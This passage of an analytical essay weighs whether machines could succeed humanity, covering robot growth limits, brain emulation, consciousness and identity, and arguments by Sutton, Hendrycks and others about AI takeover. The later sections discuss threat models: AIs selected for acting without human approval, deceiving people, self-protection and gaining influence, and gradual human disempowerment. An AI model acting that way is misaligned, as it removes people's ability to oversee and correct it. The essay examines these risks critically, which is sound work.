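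Energy sets a similar limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and a thousand times that is about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Long before energy use reached that level, growth would depend on how quickly machines could build power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had doubled a few times, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

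Neither limit does much to prevent succession, because succession doesn't require the economy to grow a thousandfold. Five billion robots drawing a kilowatt each would use 5 terawatts, a quarter of the power people use now.

Governments could slow this down, because mines, factories and power lines need land and permits and are much easier to inspect than software. The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined Congress arguing bitterly over whether to license a machine that builds copies of itself from desert rock and sunlight. Binder argues that a ban would have to hold everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and better armed within a few years. This argument, like Vinge's about competition, is weaker against an agreement among all countries, which should be easier to check because heavy industry is so visible.

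Experience, by contrast, speeds growth by lowering costs. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in production, and Forethought expects that number to be between one and five for robots. Suppose it is three, and that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, production increases a thousandfold in about five and a half years. But on the same assumptions it would reach infinity after six years, as von Foerster's population curve did in 2026, so this pattern can't hold for long. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder makes a more modest estimate of four to eight months per doubling, assuming factories can change their methods to suit robots.

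### Robots in 2026

The world is a long way from yearly doublings. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of working factory robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. The federation expects annual installations to rise by about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

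Most of these robots are fixed arms with narrow jobs. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59 per cent of the new ones move objects around or load other machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder. They do these jobs very well, but none of them could walk over to a broken pump and fix it.

Humanoid robots might eventually run an economy without people. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* reports that companies bought only about 7,000 of them for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of the buyers wanted them to generate training data for AI models, and carmakers testing them typically have fewer than ten. Bank of America nevertheless forecasts that deliveries will reach 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, roughly doubling every year.

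Prices are already low. Binder cites a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500. Control software is also improving, and robots with simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. So far, this fits Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies. But each car plant has only a handful of humanoids, which fits Lee's warning that a working prototype is a long way from a useful workforce. Lee says a rapid increase in cheap, repairable humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong.

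### Whether the successor needs nanotechnology

A machine successor doesn't need nanotechnology, such as a desktop factory that builds things atom by atom. Ordinary industry can already reproduce all its own equipment using human labour. If robots could do all of that work, including the 1 per cent that is hardest to automate, machines could sustain themselves with steel, concrete and conventional chip factories. This would take better robots and a great deal of construction.

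Nanotechnology could still matter if robots proved unworkable. Lee suggests that a hand that heals itself may require something closer to biology than to steel and plastic, and that developing it could take decades. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would be closer to Jones's soft, wet nanotechnology than to Drexler's miniature factories, and they would still have to pass through the laboratory stages that nobody has yet completed.

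It would also make growth much faster. Forethought estimates the limits from living things. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and both have brains and build themselves from food. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory might need longer than that to collect the energy to copy itself. But even at the rats' pace, ten doublings would take little more than a year. The ordinary route would take at least a decade and fill the landscape with mines, factories and power lines, so people would have far more time to notice it and decide whether to let it continue.

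## Whether human minds could move into machines

Factories and robots could sustain a machine civilisation without any person living on in it. Conversion also requires moving particular people into the machines. Kurzweil expects nanobots to do this by adding artificial thought to a living brain. Two other proposals would copy the brain itself. In one, a surgeon would replace it layer by layer while the patient is awake. In the other, technicians would preserve it, scan it and rebuild it as software. Whether such a copy would think as the original did is a scientific question, but whether it would be the same person is partly a philosophical one.

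### Moravec's surgeon

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), imagines an operation on a conscious patient:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind stands beside the patient.
2. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres of tissue and record the signals passing between its neurons.
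3. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient gets a button. While they hold it down, electrodes override the layer's signals with the program's, so a small part of their nervous system is running on the computer. They should notice no difference.
5. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything.
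6. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty.
7. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body dies. The computer connects to a new body, and the patient opens their eyes.

This procedure is attractive because the patient can test each replacement layer before losing the original. But a few minutes of testing can't cover everything. A replacement might match perfectly throughout the operation and still lack a childhood memory that nothing in the operating theatre brought to mind, or it might learn differently from real tissue over the next ten years.

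Step 2 is far beyond current technology. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, but the method is often too slow to pick out individual signals. Physical constraints make it very hard to record a whole mammalian brain, partly because the animal has to stay alive. Dead tissue is easier to map in this respect, since researchers can take as long as they need to image it.

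### Scan and emulate

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on dead tissue in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. The main steps are:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. **Slice.** A machine cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick.
3. **Image.** Electron microscopes photograph every section, in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
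4. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes.
5. **Model.** Researchers give every neuron and synapse equations describing how it responds to its inputs.
6. **Run.** A computer calculates the state of the whole network from moment to moment, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

Allen argued against Kurzweil that scientists were unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom think emulating a brain would require much less understanding. The builders would have to know how each type of part behaves, but not how the parts together produce a joke or a memory. Similarly, a programmer can write a console emulator without knowing what happens in any of the games.

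Whole brain emulation assumes that there is a level of detail below which a model of the brain can ignore what happens, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property. Their logic depends on whether a voltage is high or low, so an emulator can ignore the individual electrons. But small eddies in a turbulent fluid affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. If brains were like turbulent fluids at every level of detail, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

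Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what a human emulation would require at different levels:

| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Each neuron's firing | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 |
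| The above, plus proteins | 10 million | 10^26 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Sandberg and Bostrom claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy even then, but they still show how much the requirements depend on the level of detail. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need a level somewhere between the firing of each neuron and the concentrations of small molecules. Across that range, the storage needed rises about 125-fold and the computing power ten-million-fold. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so the lower computing figure would take two or three such machines and the higher about 25 million.

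Newer estimates for simple models are a little more encouraging. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, simulating all 86 billion would take at most about 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, which is within Fugaku's range, and about 2,600 terabytes of memory. Human neurons are probably more demanding, and the processors would also have to exchange data fast enough. Even so, computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than not knowing what to put in the computer.

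### What the fly models can do

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal whose whole brain scientists have mapped synapse by synapse. Such a map is called a connectome. The FlyWire connectome, finished in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues had described in a 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026).

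Wiring alone explains a surprising amount. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a very simple working model. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, which fade over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they are predicted to excite or inhibit others. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

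The researchers then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. It predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did when the researchers activated them in living flies. Four of the other 95 types did too. The predictions were about 95 per cent accurate, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, since only 14 types had the effect. Stronger evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of those 14 with one false positive. In simulations with the correct connection strengths, sugar-sensing neurons always activated the feeding neuron. When the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, this happened in only 1 simulation out of 100.

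One type of neuron that matters for feeding in real flies seemed irrelevant in the model. Further experiments suggested that these neurons rely on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the virtual world, and a few of its neurons send back commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Separate software, already trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Preserving Hope points out that a short script could have replaced the brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk.

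The Transmitter reports that two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton demonstrated the problem by making a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body controlled by a model of a worm's nervous system. If a model of a worm's nervous system can drive the fly body, the body's movements are poor evidence that a model of a fly's brain is working. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious than the announcement. It acknowledges that engineers chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

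After the release of the male fly map, hobbyists connected it to video games including Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned one track and couldn't play others. But the new map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's virtual fly lacked, so a future model could compute the leg movements itself.

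### From a fly to a person

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Compared with a fly | 1 | 500 times | about 600,000 times |
| Largest synapse-level map | whole brain | about 0.2% of the brain | about 0.00007% of the brain |

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days, watching the machine in shifts around the clock. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices and produced two petabytes of data. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. At the same pace, those microscopes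 would need about 250 years for a whole mouse brain and 700,000 years for a human one.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. The essay's newer figure is about five years and $100 million. A swelling gel can now enlarge the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see its connections, protein labels give neurons different colours, and AI can check much of the tracing. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so the newer figure works out to about $1.40 each. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion, and probably more because human neurons are larger. A research programme could conceivably spend that much, though it is expensive for one person.

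A complete map records which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. According to Mineault, it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, and how each neuron responds electrically. The images also show very little about which molecules sit at each synapse. Hormones and other chemicals can change how whole circuits behave, so the same wiring may produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a full one. An emulation meant to go on living also needs the rules by which experience alters the connections.

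Scientists could fill some of these gaps with general rules. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend mapping and recording the same small animals very thoroughly, learning how structure predicts function, and then applying the results to mammals. But flies may be unusually easy to study this way. Their brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. General rules are most likely to miss what makes one human different from another.

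Sandberg and Bostrom treat a model with the normal behaviour of its species and a model of one individual as separate achievements. Moving a human mind into a machine would require a model of the individual. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it resembles mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse.

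A good test would be to train a fly to avoid a smell that flies normally like, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids the smell too. None of the fly models described here comes close to passing. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Given the state of its fly model, Eon seems very unlikely to produce a mouse model that deserves to be called an emulation by then. The Asimov Press essay's expectation of a human emulation within a few decades is harder to dismiss.

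### Hanson's economy of emulations

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, has explored since the 1990s what might happen if emulation worked and came before AI could match people. His fullest account is *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulated person who can work and, most importantly, whom employers can copy.

If a good lawyer earns $100 an hour and the hardware to run one em costs $2 an hour, whoever owned a lawyer's emulation, or the em itself, could profit by making another copy and renting it out. Other owners could do the same, and the copies would compete until a lawyer's wage fell close to $2. Hanson expects this to happen in nearly every job. Most ems would descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and many would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Some would be temporary copies that did an afternoon's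 work and then ended.

Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month or so. That is much faster than the yearly doubling Binder calculated for automated factories, so it would need far quicker manufacturing as well as cheap minds. Biological people could not live on an em's wage, so they would have to live on investments, and anyone who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

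Ems would inherit more from humanity than most other possible successors. They would remember human childhoods, speak human languages and presumably keep human social habits. But this inheritance would be very narrow if most ems descended from a few hundred people.

The scenario depends heavily on whether brain emulation arrives before human-level AI. Hanson thought that AI, at its past pace, might need another two to four centuries to reach the human level. But AI systems are already speeding up AI research, while the most advanced brain models simulate how a fly switches between walking and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

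If capable AI comes first, a brain emulation can't charge more than an AI that does the same job, and the emulation probably costs more to run. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate each neuron's firing is a thousand times Carlsmith's estimate of what is needed to match the brain's abilities. Their estimate for simulating voltages and currents is ten million times Carlsmith's. Much of that computing goes to biological detail that is irrelevant to work such as drafting a legal contract.

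Employers would then have little reason to pay for emulation, and people would mostly want it in order to go on living. Emulation might still arrive, perhaps sooner, because AI already helps to trace neurons. But emulations would enter a world where machines did most of the work, so they would not gain power simply by being the workforce. Some people have hoped emulations could make AI safer by giving it human values. That hope originally motivated the Asimov Press essay, but its author has become less sure of it because AI is developing so quickly.

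### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Anyone thinking of becoming an em should care whether ems have experiences, even if an employer might not. Moravec's button lets patients compare how things feel with and without the program, but it can't detect a loss of experience. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue, the rest of the brain behaves in the same way and the patient says "no difference", whether or not some experience has gone missing.

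Chalmers turned this into an argument that experience would remain, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The fading-qualia argument runs like this:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a brain would have no experiences even if its parts interacted exactly as the neurons did.
2. Replace a person's neurons with silicon parts one at a time. Each part responds to its inputs just as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
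3. Experience must disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and none, which is very hard to believe.
5. If it fades, then halfway through the person sees only a faint pink where they used to see bright red. Yet they still insist, sincerely and with their reasoning intact, that they see bright red.
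6. It is implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

The argument depends mainly on step 6. People do make mistakes about their own minds, and some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. Chalmers answers that such patients have impaired reasoning or access to information, whereas the half-silicon person functions normally. This difference would make the half-silicon person's error stranger, but not impossible, and Chalmers presents the argument as one about plausibility.

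The philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation very differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one of his versions, the patient feels their sight disappearing and wants to shout that they are going blind, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. But if every part still does what it did before, nothing in the brain corresponds to the patient's panic or their new wish to shout.

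Searle's more powerful objection is that simulating something doesn't duplicate it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he noted that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. He also imagined a man following a program to open and close valves in a huge system of water pipes, so that the pipes simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do.

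The usual reply is that some things do survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really can beat you. The question is whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle assumes in his examples that it is like rain. Chalmers's fading-qualia argument gives some reason to think otherwise, but it involves physical parts that replace neurons one for one. In an ordinary computer, a few processors update billions of numbers in turn, so someone could accept the argument for a silicon brain and still doubt that a program has the same organisation as the brain it simulates.

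The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a biological reason for doubt in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains evolved to keep bodies within the narrow range of conditions they need to survive, and Seth thinks our most basic feelings come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body. Living cells also constantly rebuild themselves. A computer running a program does nothing comparable, and the program can be paused for a year without harm.

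Seth also questions whether anyone could carry out the replacement Chalmers imagines. In a computer, software is separate from hardware, but in a brain, what a neuron does is closely tied to how it stays alive. If a neuron's firing depends partly on its need to clear waste, for example, a silicon part without metabolism would not respond in exactly the same way.

An engineer could add a variable for the waste to the model and make the firing depend on it. This would take more computing, but it would restore the behaviour. Seth can then reply that simulated metabolism isn't metabolism, which is the same argument Searle made about the storm. Chalmers had already rejected the general idea in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), holding that silicon is as suitable as carbon because what matters is how the parts connect. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long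 and colleagues, 2023) adopted a similar position as a working assumption. Seth's view explains why all clearly conscious beings are alive. But they are also all made of carbon and descended from the same ancestors, so the pattern can't show which of these features matters.

The same dispute applies to AIs that were not copied from a human mind. If consciousness requires life, neither an emulation nor a language model has it. If the right organisation is enough, the case for an emulation is stronger, because an accurate one would copy an organisation that we know to be conscious, while a language model's organisation is very different. A language model's descriptions of its own feelings are also weak evidence of consciousness, because developers trained it on people's descriptions of theirs. A person could therefore reasonably expect emulations to be conscious and remain undecided about every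 other machine.

### Whether it would be the same person

Suppose that emulations are conscious, and that a technician scans Anna's brain without harming it. The emulation starts up and remembers lying down in the scanner, where Anna is still lying. If the technician offered to kill her because she would live on in the computer, she would presumably refuse. Destructive scanning produces the same kind of emulation but kills Anna in the process. It is hard to see how her death could turn the copy into her.

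Now suppose Anna has died, and the technician runs her file on two computers, one in Leeds and one in Lima. Both emulations remember her childhood, and neither has a better claim to be her. They can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person. They are different people, since within a day they have different memories, and one could be deleted while the other carries on.

Gradual replacement looks safer. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with parts that work the same way. Nobody would say that he died in the first month, and no later month seems worse than the one before. After a hundred months his brain is entirely artificial, and he still seems to be himself. If so, it is hard to say why making the same replacement in an afternoon, as Moravec's surgeon does, or in a second would kill him.

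Arguments by small steps can mislead, since losing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, but losing enough of them does. Gradual replacement also only postpones the problem of the two copies, because once Moravec's patient is a program, someone can run it on a second machine. Moravec welcomes this and suggests keeping backups in case of accidents. He also suggests sending a copy to explore a neutron star while the original stays at home, but he never says which of the two would be the patient.

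The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people were wrong to worry about identity here, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to their later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines dividing his brain and transplanting each half into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, for the same reason that the emulations in Leeds and Lima can't both be Anna. Yet if only one half had survived, he would have counted that as living on, so he asks how a double success could be a failure. Psychological continuity, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two.

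On this view, Anna has most of what she should want from survival if either emulation runs, and the question of which one is really her has no deep answer. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this view by counting an emulation as a success if it is either the same person or a "surviving continuer". Many people can follow Parfit's reasoning and still feel that their experience would end in the scanner. Parfit admitted that he sometimes found his conclusion hard to believe.

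Surviving the upload is easier on Parfit's view, but survival afterwards is less assured because psychological connections can weaken. Moravec expects uploaded people to swap memories and skills until most of what anyone remembers happened to somebody else. After enough swapping, there might be very little left of Anna, even though nobody would have died on any particular day.

### What conversion needs that replacement doesn't

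An AI that replaces a lawyer only has to do the work. It can think in a completely different way, and its developers can retrain it if it makes mistakes. Anna's emulation has to be like Anna, so it would have failed if it didn't recognise her brother, even if it were a better lawyer than she was.

Moving human minds into machines would be harder than replacing humans with machines, and success would be much harder to check. Researchers would have to find out which details of a brain carry memory and character, then preserve, read and reproduce them. For the emulations to count as people living on, they would have to be conscious and keep either the original people's identity or their psychological continuity, in Parfit's sense. Tests of behaviour can't settle whether they meet either condition. Replacement doesn't depend on any of this, since unconscious machines could still run the mines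 and power stations.

Conversion also requires a separate scan for each person, whereas developers can train one AI and copy it a million times. Even if the price of a scan fell from $120 billion to $10,000, scanning eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, and each of them would have to agree to it or have somebody decide for them. Anyone who died before the technology was ready could be scanned only if their brain had been preserved well enough.

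## Whether machines would take over from people, and whether they should

Machines could replace people without anyone's brain being scanned, but only if control passed from people to machines. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks some change of this kind is inevitable and that people should be proud of it. He could be right that it is inevitable but wrong that people should be proud of it.

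### Sutton's four steps

Sutton gave his argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

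Step 1 is true, but it makes restraint difficult rather than impossible, since countries have held back technologies without a world government. Every member of the United Nations ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. Those were fairly easy cases, because industry had substitutes for the chemicals and a country gains little by cloning people. AI offers much larger rewards, which is why Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban.

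Succession could happen even if step 2 were false. Sutton considers large language models a dead end, because he thinks they imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Yet developers have made a lot of progress with them without a theory of intelligence. This progress also fits poorly with Sutton's description of AI's arrival as a change from replication to design. People can have children without understanding how a child's intelligence works, he says, but they will understand the minds they design and can alter them at will. Nobody understands today's neural networks that well, so if one of their near descendants took over, it would in this respect be more like a child than a designed machine.

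Physical limits allow intelligence well above the human level, so step 3 depends mostly on whether people choose to continue. Sutton assumes they will because nobody can stop everyone, which repeats step 1. If governments could agree on a limit and enforce it, both steps would fail.

Sutton predicts succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so his conclusion allows for people being converted as well as replaced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the future similarly in 2017. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. The article raises the questions of who would get to merge and who would own the computers that the merged minds ran on. If only a few rich people could afford to merge, everyone else would still be succeeded,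 whether by machines or by the people who had merged.

The strength of Sutton's prediction depends heavily on how much augmentation it requires. If a prime minister with a very good AI adviser counts as an augmented human, it may come true without anything most people would call succession. If the artificial part has to do nearly all the thinking, as Kurzweil expects it will, the prediction is much stronger.

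### Intelligence and power

Step 4 matters most to the argument. The best evidence for it is the gap between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests.

Among people, intelligence and power are much less closely connected. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided where to drop it. Countries rarely choose their most intelligent citizen as leader. People get power from property, law, armies and personal loyalty. An AI that plans a company's strategy brilliantly doesn't own any of its shares as a result, and the directors can ignore its plan or buy a different AI.

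Sutton could reply that the differences between people are small compared with how far machines might exceed them. But the comparison with chimpanzees also has a weakness, because chimpanzees didn't build the first humans, choose what to train them to do or own the humans' food supply. People would start out owning all the chips and power stations, and the machines would need human labour for some time.

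The machines might also have trouble acting together. Sutton imagines an AI that sends a copy of itself to learn about Indonesia. If the original then absorbs what the copy has learned, it might also take in viruses or hidden goals that change or even destroy it. Minds that can't safely trust their own copies might not unite against people, although rival machines could still do people a lot of harm.

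However, step 4 could come true without machines seizing control. Their owners could hand over decisions one at a time because each handover benefits them.

### Selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained why the handovers might favour the wrong machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, if it varies, later generations keep features of earlier ones, and some variants spread better than others. AIs already differ from one another. Developers build new versions from old ones and copy their competitors' successes, and customers use some AIs far more than others.

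Companies and armies will tend to prefer AIs that get more done with less supervision. If an AI that never waits for human approval has 1 per cent of a market, and its use grows by 10 per cent a month relative to that of more careful AIs, it will have half the market in about four years. This can happen even if no customer wants people to lose control, since each may only want their work done sooner.

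Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour AIs that deceive people, protect themselves and gain influence, since all of these can help an AI spread. An obvious reply is that people do the selecting. Farmers bred sheep to be docile, and customers and regulators could likewise favour honest, obedient machines.

That works best where bad behaviour is easy to see, as when a self-driving car crashes. Sheep can't pretend to be docile in order to be bred, but an AI that merely appears honest may win as many customers as one that is honest, and it may be cheaper to make. So the strength of Hendrycks's argument depends on how well people can inspect the AIs they are selecting. He thinks the outcome can still be changed, and recommends giving AIs better motives, restricting what they can do, and designing institutions in which cooperative AIs do better than selfish ones.

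### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI schemed against them. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. Culture needs people to make and pass on ideas. If AIs could do all of this more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people wanted.

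If a tenth of all workers go on strike, a government that raises 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 6 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts, and will probably negotiate. If it raises only 5 per cent from wages and the rest from automated companies, it loses half of 1 per cent. The strikers then have much less leverage, even though their grievances and votes are the same.

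The losses in different institutions could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employed many people could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suited them, and AI-written media could persuade voters that the laws were sensible. Voters would then have to rely on a weakened state to correct an economy that no longer depended on them.

Some oil-rich states already show part of the pattern, since rulers with oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes. Norway, the usual counterexample, had a strong democracy before it found oil and has kept it. But Norway still needs people to teach in its schools and run its hospitals, so its experience can't show what happens to a democracy that needs nobody's work.

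Shareholders are a better counterexample. They control companies without doing any of the work, because the law gives them that right. Citizens could hold a similar position in an automated economy. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec imagined people voting to tax automated industries and living on the pensions. But shareholders rely on courts and police, which other people staff. If machines did those jobs as well, the owners' rights and the pensioners' income would last only as long as the machines respected them.

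For this reason, gradual disempowerment supports Sutton's step 4 better than the comparison with chimpanzees does. It requires only machines that are good enough and cheap enough, not hostility or a sudden leap in intelligence. People would also have years in which they still had leverage and could use it to protect themselves by law. The result would be a loss of influence, which could stop well short of human extinction.

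### If people wait long enough

Sutton doesn't specify how long he means by "over time". The historian Steven Dick's Intelligence Principle holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, so if a culture can improve intelligence, it will. Dick applies this to civilisations on other planets, some of which might be millions or even billions of years older than ours. On that timescale, a treaty that delayed AI for a few centuries would hardly matter.

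The cosmologist Martin Rees takes a similarly long view and sees no reason to think that evolution will end with humans. The Sun will shine for more than another five billion years, longer than life has existed on Earth. Faggella's summary in *Martin Rees* describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. In his book *On the Future* (2018), Rees suggested that settlers on Mars might begin the change because they would be badly adapted to the planet and far from any regulator.

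Dick's principle has at least one exception. People have bred cattle and dogs for thousands of years, but they have nearly always refused, for moral reasons, to breed one another for intelligence. Dick could answer that they improved intelligence by other means, such as writing and schools, and that a few thousand years is not very long.

The view that machine builders will inevitably succeed in the long run assumes that people never get much better at restraint. Suppose that every country bans superintelligence, and that in each century there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody breaks the ban and builds it. The ban then has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. If the risk stays constant, however small it is, somebody will eventually build superintelligence. But if the risk halved every century because enforcement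 improved, the ban would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. People may never improve much, but neither Dick's principle nor the Sun's remaining lifetime is evidence that they won't.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Two leading AI companies called for restraint on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding one. Companies would therefore need permission to do what Sutton's step 3 predicts.

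Altman and Brockman set no figure for the first limit and named nobody to enforce it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as roughly equal, although o1 scored much higher on the capabilities index that Kaplan used.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on what developers and governments choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's essay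 follows one from September that called for a slowdown.

Amodei also wants legislation. The principles that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* include independent testing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. The speed limit matters most for succession, since people would have little chance to intervene if machines designed several generations of new machines on their own.

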